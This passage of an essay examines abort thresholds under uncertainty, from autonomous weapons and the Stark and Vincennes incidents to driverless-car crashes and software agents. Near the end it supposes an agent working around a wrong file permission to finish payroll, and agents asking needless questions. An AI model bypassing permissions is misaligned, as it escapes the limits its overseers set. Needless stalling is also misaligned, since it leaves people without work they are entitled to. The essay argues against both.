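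The June 2026 draft by the chair of the UN expert group leaves the dispute over delegation open. According to Sari, it requires an appropriate level of human judgment and control but not constant direct control. The draft also requires armies to operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". This could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, as the ICRC wants, or only that a person must be responsible for it. The draft doesn't indicate which tasks an army may give to the weapon. Several delegations have objected that appropriate control is too vague and does not clearly reflect existing law.

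The draft definition excludes weapons when the personnel involved determine "the specific target or group of targets". Some delegations fear that an army could avoid the rules by having someone approve whatever the machine proposes. That fear seems reasonable given the evidence on automation bias. Sari would define "selecting" broadly enough to include identifying a target, so that a nominal approval at the end would not exempt the weapon.

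States did not resolve these questions when they met in Geneva in November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The talks took place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States. Meanwhile, each army has to work out from existing law and its own policies whether an operator must be able to reach the weapon, and what the weapon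 should do if nobody can.

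## Who bears the cost of false aborts

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship never fired back, and 37 sailors died. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the same gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

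The official inquiries do not straightforwardly support either making a weapon fire sooner, as an engineer who studied only the *Stark* might, or making it wait, as one who studied only the *Vincennes* might.

### The Stark

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the inquiry into the attack, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his report with the opinions blacked out. An American radar plane had been tracking the Mirage for about an hour, and the captain had told the officer running the ship's operations room to watch it closely. At 21:03, with the fighter 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked that officer for permission to radio a warning. The officer replied, "No, wait". Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. The Iraqi pilot fired the first missile at 21:07. The crew sent their first warning at 21:08, and the missile hit at 21:09.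 The ship's Phalanx gun stayed on standby throughout.

The crew had expected the fighter to fly past. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and passed over American warships every day. Iraq was practically an ally, so commanders also worried about shooting down one of its aircraft by mistake. But the crew had been warned in briefings that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, and their rules of engagement included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." In passages the Institute quotes, Sharp concluded that these rules were enough for the ship to defend itself without taking the first hit, and that the captain "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership."

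The *Stark* case is therefore a weak argument for firing sooner. The ship's crew could have radioed the pilot earlier, locked their fire-control radar on to the fighter and turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, all without firing. Three days earlier, the destroyer *Coontz* had radioed another Mirage at 39 miles, turned broadside and put a missile on its launcher, and that pilot never turned towards the ship.

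### The Vincennes

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield with both civilian and military traffic, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the ship in Iranian territorial waters at the time.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Department of Defense, 1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. An operator picked up a brief identification signal of a kind associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground, and wrongly matched it to the airliner. The ship's computers showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, and it was inside its air corridor. Yet shortly before the captain fired, an operator reported that it was descending towards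 the ship. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the operator to distort the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain, who was still directing the gun battle, relied on what his officers told him.

The mistaken F-14 report may not have been decisive. The crew had already labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought they would probably have acted the same way without the report. He believed the captain had to treat a possible attacker the same way as an F-14. This reverses the doubt rule by making missing information a reason to fire. The airliner's silence also counted against it, although Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

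Fogarty found that no one in the Navy had been negligent or culpable. Crowe assigned principal responsibility to Iran because it let an airliner fly into a gunfight. But Fogarty also concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

The attack on the *Stark* probably made this crew readier to fire. After it, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Fogarty's list of 16 main grounds for the captain's decision includes "The Stark incident", but also the gun battle with Iran in April 1988, a warning about attacks over the holiday weekend and the unanswered radio calls. The effect of the *Stark* attack can't be separated from these. The captain had also planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about half as far, so avoiding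 another *Stark* was evidently not his only concern.

### Who pays for each mistake

Suppose the truck on the road behind the front was carrying mortar shells under its tarpaulin, and the weapon aborted its attack. The attacking army has wasted a flight and lost a target. If the shells reach a mortar that is firing at one of its platoons, soldiers may die waiting for support. If the enemy fires them at a village, the false abort harms civilians whom the strike would have protected. And if enough trucks get through, the war may last longer and kill people elsewhere.

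| Who pays | For which mistake | How they pay | Their say in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacking force | False abort | Lost targets, time and equipment, sometimes lives | It usually sets the threshold |
| Troops awaiting support | False abort | Deaths and injuries from attacks that continue | Some, through their commanders |
| Civilians the strike would have protected | False abort | Deaths, injuries and lost homes | Some, if the army answers to their government |
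| Civilians caught in a longer war | False abort | The same, but harder to trace | Usually very little |
| People the weapon strikes by mistake | Wrongful engagement | Deaths, injuries and lost homes | None |

False aborts can harm civilians as well as soldiers. But the harm becomes harder to predict as it gets further from the truck. A platoon can report that a mortar is firing at it now, but nobody can say how many minutes one truck adds to a war. An army could also justify almost any strike by arguing that it would shorten the war. Wrongful engagements may themselves prolong a war by driving people to join the other side.

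The people the weapon strikes by mistake can't vote for the government that sets the threshold, and they may not know the threshold exists. After the *Vincennes* disaster, Fogarty proposed warning Iran that American ships would presume aircraft flying to or from Iran harmless only if they were above 25,000 feet. Small aircraft and helicopters would have had to announce themselves by radio. Airline crews and passengers would have had to adapt to the Navy's doubts or accept the danger. The head of US Central Command rejected the proposal, saying that appropriate parts were already going through international aviation channels. According to The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents, the United States later paid the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, about $213,000 per passenger, without admitting liability.

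### How much risk soldiers should accept

Soldiers also face more risk when armies set strict thresholds. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) reports that efforts to prevent civilian harm in Afghanistan and Iraq drew criticism for exposing troops to too much risk. Britain's declaration on the doubt rule reflects a similar concern for a commander's own troops. The best-known ethical dispute about this risk concerns Israel's wars in Gaza.

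On one side are Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a general who was Israel's military intelligence chief when the dispute began. Their argument, as set out by Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, and in an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books, runs roughly as follows:

1. A democratic state's highest duty is to protect its citizens' lives, and a soldier is a citizen in uniform.
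2. The state therefore needs an overwhelming reason to put a soldier in danger, such as defending its other citizens.
3. If terrorists fight from among civilians in territory that the state does not control, the terrorists are primarily responsible for harm to their neighbours.
4. The army must still try to reduce that harm, for instance by warning people to leave, but it need not expose soldiers to extra danger to do so.

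Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, both philosophers, want soldiers to fight near foreign civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were noncombatants", as Rocker (2009), in *Bombing civilians*, quotes them. Their main reasons are these:

1. Attacking soldiers impose risks on the civilians around them, and they must try to reduce those risks whatever the civilians' nationality.
2. Warnings are not enough, because some people are too old or sick to leave, are caring for others or have nowhere to go.
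3. An army therefore has to find out who has stayed, which will probably put soldiers in danger.
4. So soldiers must accept some extra danger to spare civilians.

Margalit and Walzer's claim concerns people whom a state's own soldiers endanger. They do not claim that the state owes foreigners everything it owes its citizens. In a reply to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues, they give health care and police protection as examples of duties that a state does not have beyond its border.

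Kasher and Yadlin ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than the life of a terrorist's neighbour who chooses not to leave. A letter to The New York Review of Books adds that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, so they did not choose the danger as professional soldiers do. This makes it harder to justify asking them to accept extra risk, but a child in the next flat did not choose the danger either.

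The distinction based on control of territory is less convincing. Margalit and Walzer imagine Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seizing an Israeli kibbutz. Kasher and Yadlin agree that Israeli soldiers would have to protect the people there, because the kibbutz is in Israel. But Margalit and Walzer point out that Hezbollah would control it, just as an enemy usually controls the ground an army attacks.

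Walzer's *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin* (2016) makes the best case against refusing all extra risk to soldiers. Kasher and Yadlin accept the rule of proportionality, which sometimes forbids the method of attack that is safest for soldiers because it would kill too many civilians. In those cases, an army that refuses all extra risk must either break the rule or give up the attack. Walzer thinks soldiers should accept "some risk", but he admits that this gives officers no precise guidance.

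Bohrer and Osiel, in *Proportionality in Military Force*, write that the legal philosopher David Luban starts from the equal value of soldiers' and civilians' lives. One objection is that soldiers are worth more to the war effort because they are also military assets. Luban replies in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* that this counts a soldier's value twice, as a person and as a rifleman, but counts everyone else's only once, even that of a civilian who is the village's only doctor. Another objection is that a public that won't tolerate military deaths may stop supporting the war, which would make protecting soldiers a military necessity. Luban rejects this too, because it would mean that the less willing a country was to fight, the weaker its duty to fight well.

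Haque holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. This view gives an army reason to put the cost ratio above 1 even if each mistake would kill one person. Valuing soldiers' and civilians' lives equally would not by itself justify that. Kasher and Yadlin could object that a state that orders a soldier to hold fire does more than fail to prevent a death, because it also put the soldier in danger. That is a good reason for the state not to send soldiers on missions they can't carry out lawfully, but it doesn't make the civilian any more liable to attack.

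Most of this dispute concerns civilians near a lawful target. The case for accepting risk is stronger when the target itself may be a civilian, because if a family is in the truck, the weapon is aimed at them.

### When nobody is on board

When the attacker is a drone, even Kasher and Yadlin's position supports the argument in *Out of the Loop* that an uncrewed weapon can wait. They object to putting soldiers in extra danger, but they accept that an army should bear other costs to spare civilians, and in their words "cost" does not require "jeopardy". A lost drone is such a cost, so if only the weapon is at risk, both sides have reason to demand restraint.

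A drone that keeps aborting achieves nothing, but a failed mission matters only because of its consequences. If the army can send another drone the next day, it has lost little. But if the target is a truck about to supply a mortar that is firing at a platoon, the soldiers' lives count in the decision to abort, even though none of them is aboard the drone.

Suppose a wrongful engagement would kill a family of four, and that on average one person dies for every ten ammunition trucks that get through. Counting only deaths, a wrongful engagement is 40 times as bad as a false abort, so the weapon should require about 98% confidence before it strikes. If the platoon would lose two soldiers because this truck got through, the ratio falls to 2 and the threshold to 67%. Haque's argument would raise both thresholds. The same cheap drone can therefore have very different thresholds depending on whom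 it is protecting, which makes its price a poor guide to its threshold.

A ship's missile defence is different because a false abort can kill the people the system exists to protect. If we weight a mistaken shot by the 290 deaths in the *Vincennes* case and a false abort by the 37 on the *Stark*, the ratio is about 8 and the threshold for firing is 89%. The captain could not have known either number, and a successful attack might have killed many more than 37 of the crew. But Crowe wrote that commanding officers "have to go with the weight of evidence", which sounds closer to 50%, a very low standard for shooting at something that may be an airliner.

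The danger of holding fire also depends on what other defences remain. A ship may be able to let a doubtful aircraft come closer and shoot at any missile it launches. There is much less doubt about a missile than about an aircraft, so in practice the ship can fire at it on less evidence without endangering airliners. The U.S. Naval Institute thought the *Stark*'s Phalanx might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship. But no crew can rely on a last line of defence that works only some of the time. Crowe pointed out that the *Vincennes* was also running out of room to use its longer-range missiles.

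Firing by default is easier to justify against a missile than against a truck, so designers should set the default separately for each kind of target, even when one system handles both missiles and aircraft.

Removing the crew can also make an army less careful. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* considers the problems that "risk-free" warfare creates for the ethics of killing. A drone can hold fire without endangering a crew, but it will do so only if the army using it wants it to. If armies use drones mainly to carry out more strikes, civilians could be worse off even if each drone holds fire more readily than a pilot would.

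### What an army notices

An army that buys such a weapon has good reason to care about false aborts, because many of them harm it directly. The evidence of a wrongful strike is often behind enemy lines, whereas the weapon's log records every strike it aborts. If the weapon's owners count each destroyed truck as a success until someone proves otherwise, a reckless weapon will look more efficient than a cautious one.

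Official figures can badly understate the harm, as they did for the coalition's air strikes in Iraq. First accounts can also be wrong in the attacker's favour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's early statements about Flight 655 with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the plane was diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour, all of which made it look more like an attacking aircraft. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor, at between 400 and 475.

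The officers of the two ships also faced different consequences. The Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted* reports that the *Stark*'s captain and weapons officer agreed to leave the Navy, and that the captain complained the inquiry had not gone "high enough". Nobody on the *Vincennes* faced discipline. The general in charge of US Central Command issued a private letter of censure to the ship's air-defence officer for passing on false reports without checking them, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. These outcomes don't prove a double standard, because the *Stark*'s crew had neglected basic precautions, while the *Vincennes*'s captain was acting on false reports. But an officer who looked only at the consequences would conclude that firing was safer for their career.

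Users will also find ways around a system that interrupts them too often. One of the *Stark*'s operators had switched off the audible alarm for incoming missiles because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him. If a weapon aborts at every mattress and tarpaulin, its crew will be tempted to lower its threshold or turn off the abort setting. An army therefore needs to reduce false aborts to keep the safeguard in use, with better sensors and a narrower target profile where possible. It should also record any change to the threshold as carefully as it records a strike.

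To see whether the balance is right, the army would have to investigate a sample of strikes and a sample of aborts in the same way. It would miss wrongful strikes in places nobody can reach if it relied only on complaints, and every abort would seem like a failure if it looked only at escaped targets.

### When an enemy exploits restraint

Schmitt and Schauss point out that weaker armed groups may deliberately fight near civilians or fail to distinguish themselves from them, because this makes it harder for an army that follows the law to attack. An autonomous weapon with a predictable abort rule makes this tactic easier. An enemy that learns the weapon aborts when it detects children can put children, or dummies, in its ammunition trucks.

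Kasher and Yadlin object that the standard that Margalit and Walzer demand encourages terrorism in this way. In their reply in The New York Review of Books, Margalit and Walzer acknowledge that civilians provide cover only because soldiers may not attack them. They want armies to account for the resulting risks in their tactics, since ignoring civilian immunity would remove the moral difference between the two sides. Walzer later added that those who hide among civilians bear primary but not sole responsibility for the harm.

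Firing anyway might discourage an enemy from hiding among civilians if its only aim is to save its trucks. But some groups also benefit from civilian deaths. The National Interest's *Just and Unjust Wars in Palestine* quotes Walzer describing Hamas's "strategy of putting civilians at risk for political gain". Against such an enemy, lowering the threshold for firing gives up protection for civilians without removing the enemy's reason to endanger them.

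If the enemy uses dummies, a heat sensor or a closer look may expose them. If it uses real children, better identification will confirm that they are there, and the army must decide whether it can wait, use another method or lawfully accept the harm. Neither case justifies lowering the certainty the weapon needs about the truck itself. That would endanger every family with a similar truck because of what the enemy did with one truck.

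### Who should set the ratio

Armies already tend to set rules on an acceptable ratio of casualties, Walzer said in an interview with Haaretz (2026). He added that senior Israeli officers had reportedly said Israel changed its ratio in the latest Gaza war to allow more civilian deaths. That ratio concerned civilians killed in attacks on lawful targets, not people attacked because of mistaken identity. But the reported change shows how an army can alter what it will tolerate in the middle of a war, while the people who bear the consequences have no say.

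A manufacturer should not set the ratio, because it has a commercial interest in satisfying its buyer. A commander knows more about the battlefield but is under pressure to protect troops and complete the mission. Walzer argues that philosophers can't give precise guidance from their offices and that officers in the field have to weigh the risks. That works when an officer is there, but somebody has to set an autonomous weapon's ratio before it finds the truck, and so has to turn "some risk" into a number without seeing the target.

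The government that authorises the weapon is best placed to set a minimum level of caution, with military, legal and technical advice. It can consider both its soldiers and foreign civilians, and it can answer to a parliament and courts. Commanders could then make the weapon more cautious for a particular mission, but not less. Publishing the exact threshold might help an enemy exploit it, so a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector could examine it in secret. Since the people most at risk from wrongful engagements are usually foreigners, someone in that review should have the job of arguing for them.

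Each party should be responsible for what it controlled. The government should answer for the ratio, the manufacturer for its claims about the weapon's error rates, and the commander for ensuring that those error rates still held where the weapon was sent. A government should also compensate the victims of wrongful engagements even if nobody committed a crime. Otherwise it has less reason to prevent mistakes for which no individual is to blame.

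The *Vincennes* shows how easily responsibility can disappear without such an arrangement. The captain relied on an experienced air-defence officer, who relied on operators, one of whom misread the data under stress. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* cited Pentagon sources who blamed the crew, not the ship's Aegis combat system. But the captain's large screens couldn't show an aircraft's changing altitude, so he couldn't easily see that the airliner was climbing. Crowe recommended redesigning the displays. The people who approved the original design had helped decide how much the captain would know before he fired, and an inquiry into a mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon should start with decisions like theirs.

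## Whether the rule suits vehicles and software agents

Most autonomous systems will never fire at anything. Driverless cars and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user, still have to act on uncertain information, and their designers have to decide when they should stop. Without the war, the legal rule has four parts:

1. If it is unclear whether someone or something is protected, presume that it is.
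2. Keep checking until the action is complete.
3. If a problem appears, suspend the action while more information could settle the matter, and otherwise cancel it.
4. Do everything feasible with the time and equipment available, though nobody has to be infallible.

The rule is based on the assumption that stopping by mistake does less harm than continuing by mistake. This is nearly always true for people in a truck that a weapon might target, because holding fire does not harm them. An exception is a ship that needs to fire at an incoming missile to defend itself. A car is already moving among people, so both doing nothing and stopping can be dangerous. If its software does nothing, the car continues at 45 mph, and if it brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may hit it.

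### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", its category for unknown objects. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each new label made the software disregard her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

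The software then held off braking for one second, a step Uber called "action suppression". Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software was supposed to use the second to verify the hazard and look for another path, while the human operator had a chance to take over. But it did not alert the operator during the delay. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit the woman at 39 mph.

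The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. Further contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Action suppression and suspension under Article 57 both allow time for checking, but an attacker who suspends an attack holds fire while checking the target, whereas Uber's car kept driving while it checked the hazard. The software also reversed the doubt rule by treating an unknown object as stationary and ignoring it unless it was directly in the car's path. A protective default would have treated an object whose label kept changing as a person who might step out, and slowed the car. The car would not necessarily have had to make an emergency stop. Braking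 distance grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 30 mph needs less than half the distance it would need at 45 mph.

The one-second delay was probably not the most serious fault, because the software had a much better chance to help the woman in the four seconds before it recognised the emergency. On the NTSB's figures, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. The software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash. These rough calculations assume that the brakes respond instantly.

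Uber also disabled a precaution built into the car, Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, whenever Uber's software was driving. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that they no longer interfered with Volvo's system, and the two could run together. This change was very likely feasible before the crash.

Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. More encouragingly, when Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

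### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi and drove away. Cruise, the General Motors (GM) subsidiary that owned the taxi, maintained that it could not have avoided hitting her too. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. The taxi dragged her 20 feet, which was avoidable, and caused severe injuries, though she survived.

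According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the robotaxi's software failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. These errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

Exponent's analysis was part of a report by a law firm that Cruise had hired. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's account of the companies' conduct, but the technical findings are unfavorable to Cruise.

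Pulling over is normally a safety measure, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. A rule to stop when in doubt therefore does not settle whether the car should stay where it is or move to the roadside. A confidence threshold might not have helped either, since the software may have had high confidence in its mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact. A rule about missing information would have been more useful, because the car had registered a collision with a person but had not located her, so any movement could have hurt her. The NATO crew at Grdelica made a similar mistake when they bombed the bridge again without knowing where the train had come to rest.

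The duty to keep checking must therefore also cover what the system does when it aborts. This would apply to weapons too, since a missile that turns away from a truck could still do harm where it lands.

### Testing for both errors

A carmaker can avoid false alarms by making its system slow to brake, as Uber did, or avoid missed hazards by making it brake at the slightest sign of danger. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard for automatic emergency braking that tests for both errors.

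The current text of the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car travelling at any speed between 10 and 80 km/h to stop without touching a stationary vehicle ahead, with no help from the driver. The car must also avoid pedestrian mannequins in several tests, some of them in darkness. Two further tests check for false activation by having the car drive at 80 km/h, first towards a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches, and then between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart.

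The car fails either test if its system adds braking of 0.25 g or more, enough to slow it by about 9 km/h every second. The tests allow milder braking, so a designer can have the car slow gently while its software identifies what is ahead. A weapon has no equivalent option, because it can't carry out only part of a strike.

Carmakers objected that a ban on any contact would force cars to brake too early and cause more false activations. Honda gave the example of a car parked on the right where the road curves left. The parked car is briefly straight ahead, although the driver is about to steer past it. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would detect the curve and gather more data as it approached. The agency would also hold manufacturers responsible for false activations as possible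 safety defects.

An industry group proposed a compromise for the pedestrian tests. Cars approaching at up to 30 km/h would have to avoid all contact, but cars approaching faster could hit the mannequin if they had slowed to 25 km/h or less before impact. The group argued that this would reduce false activations while keeping the risk of serious injury low. NHTSA refused because it considered hitting a person unacceptable at any speed.

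That answer is reasonable for a regulator whose main duty is safety, but earlier braking with the same sensors will still tend to cause more false activations. Performance also varied widely between systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, told NHTSA that 33 of 194 systems in 2023 models avoided the mannequin in every daytime test, and 12 of 114 avoided it in every night-time test.

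The two false-activation tests are also easy compared with real roads. They take place in dry, clear daylight with no bridges or signs overhead, so a car could pass both and still brake at the shadow of a bridge. NHTSA relies partly on drivers' complaints to fill this gap. That works better for cars than for weapons, because a driver knows at once when the car has braked for nothing.

Two other provisions address problems that armies also have. The system must warn the driver if dirt on a sensor degrades its performance, which is a simple check for doubt about the model. Manufacturers also generally may not fit an off switch, with narrow exceptions for cases such as police cars and towing. The sailor on the *Stark* could silence a distracting alarm, but a driver without an off switch can't turn the system off, so it needs to keep its false alarms rare.

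Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to meet the standard, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. It also requests data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, so the agency is reconsidering an objection it largely dismissed in 2024.

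*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the carmakers' lawsuit against the standard has been on hold since February 2025, and cites NHTSA's estimate that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The delay could therefore lead to more deaths, though fewer than 360 a year at first, because new cars replace old ones slowly. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a road-safety group that called the delay unnecessary.

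### When a software agent should ask

A software agent can often stop without endangering anyone. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent finds a folder of old invoices that may be the only copy. Leaving the folder alone keeps the server a little fuller, but if the agent deletes the folder by mistake, someone may have to spend days rebuilding the records.

Let *q* be the probability that deleting the folder is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, *h* the chance that a person who is asked will catch the mistake, and *a* the cost of asking. The agent should ask before deleting if

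h × q × L > a

Suppose a mistake would lose ten hours of work, a question takes one minute to answer, and the person asked always catches mistakes. The agent should then ask whenever the risk is above 1 in 600. If it can instead move the folder to a holding area from which anyone can restore it in five minutes, it needs to ask only if the risk is above 20%. Moving the folder is a form of suspension, and it is often better than asking because it interrupts nobody. Designers can make many other steps reversible, for instance by holding a payment for an hour before it leaves the account.

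Frequent questions also make people answer less carefully. If an agent asks about 100 folders a day, each with a 0.2% risk, a careful person spends 100 minutes answering and prevents an average loss of 120 minutes. Someone who approves each request in six seconds and catches only one mistake in twenty spends ten minutes and prevents an average loss of six. The questions then waste more time than they save, even though a person still approves every deletion. It would be better to group the folders into a single question, or to ask only about the few that the agent cannot safely move.

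A fair test of such an agent would have to count needless questions as well as missed ones, much as the braking standard uses a steel plate to check for needless braking. For each task with an ambiguous instruction, testers could add a similar task with a clear instruction, where asking counts as a failure. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by asking about everything.

Stopping can still do damage if the agent is partway through a task. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new, so that neither works. Database engineers deal with this by grouping changes so that they all take effect together or not at all. An agent that can't do this should check before it starts that it can finish or undo the step, and ask then if it is unsure.

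### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of very capable AI and to guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft explicitly ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

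This means accepting some false aborts. Suppose an agent preparing a company's payroll can't open a file because someone set the permissions wrongly. It might find another way in, and the staff would be paid on time. Under the draft, it should stop even if nobody would have minded the workaround, and the staff may be paid late.

There is a good case for accepting the tasks that fail when an agent obeys a mistaken rule. If an agent may bypass any rule it is sure is mistaken, its safety depends on that judgment, and models can be confidently wrong. A failed task is also hard to miss, so someone can correct the permissions, whereas a successful workaround may go unnoticed until it causes harm. Customers will complain about the failures they see, which pushes a company towards agents that stop too rarely. A written ranking gives its engineers a reason they can cite when they answer those complaints.

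Stopping at a faulty rule does more harm when failure is dangerous and nobody is available to fix the rule. If an agent that manages a hospital's oxygen supply is blocked by a faulty permission setting at three in the morning, failing the task could kill a patient. It is better to give the agent an authorised emergency procedure and a person to call than to let it improvise.

The requirement is also narrower than the doubt rule. It applies most clearly when the agent knows that a rule blocks its action, much as Article 57 applies once a fact becomes apparent. If the agent is unsure whether the rule covers a particular file, its designers still have to decide how much doubt should make it stop.

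### What transfers, and on what condition

The duty to keep checking suits cars and software agents at least as well as weapons, because it does not depend on which error is worse. The same is true of the duty to do everything feasible, provided that it covers the choice of equipment. Otherwise a company could switch off a working safety system, as Uber did, and then argue that its own software could do no better.

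The protective presumption also applies to vehicles and software agents, but it can't always lead to the same action. A car should presume that an unknown object near its path is a person, and an agent should presume that an unfamiliar folder is the only copy. What each should do next depends on what would protect the person or folder. The car in Tempe should have slowed down, the car in San Francisco should have stayed still, and the agent should leave the folder where it is or move it somewhere safe.

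Suspension works only if the system can wait safely. A drone can circle and an agent can leave a folder alone, but a car can't pause at 45 mph. Its designers have to work out beforehand which manoeuvre is safest in which circumstances, and the car has to check that those circumstances still hold before it acts. If a system can't wait safely, its designers can't rely on stopping as the default. They have to set the threshold by comparing the harm from stopping with the harm from carrying on.
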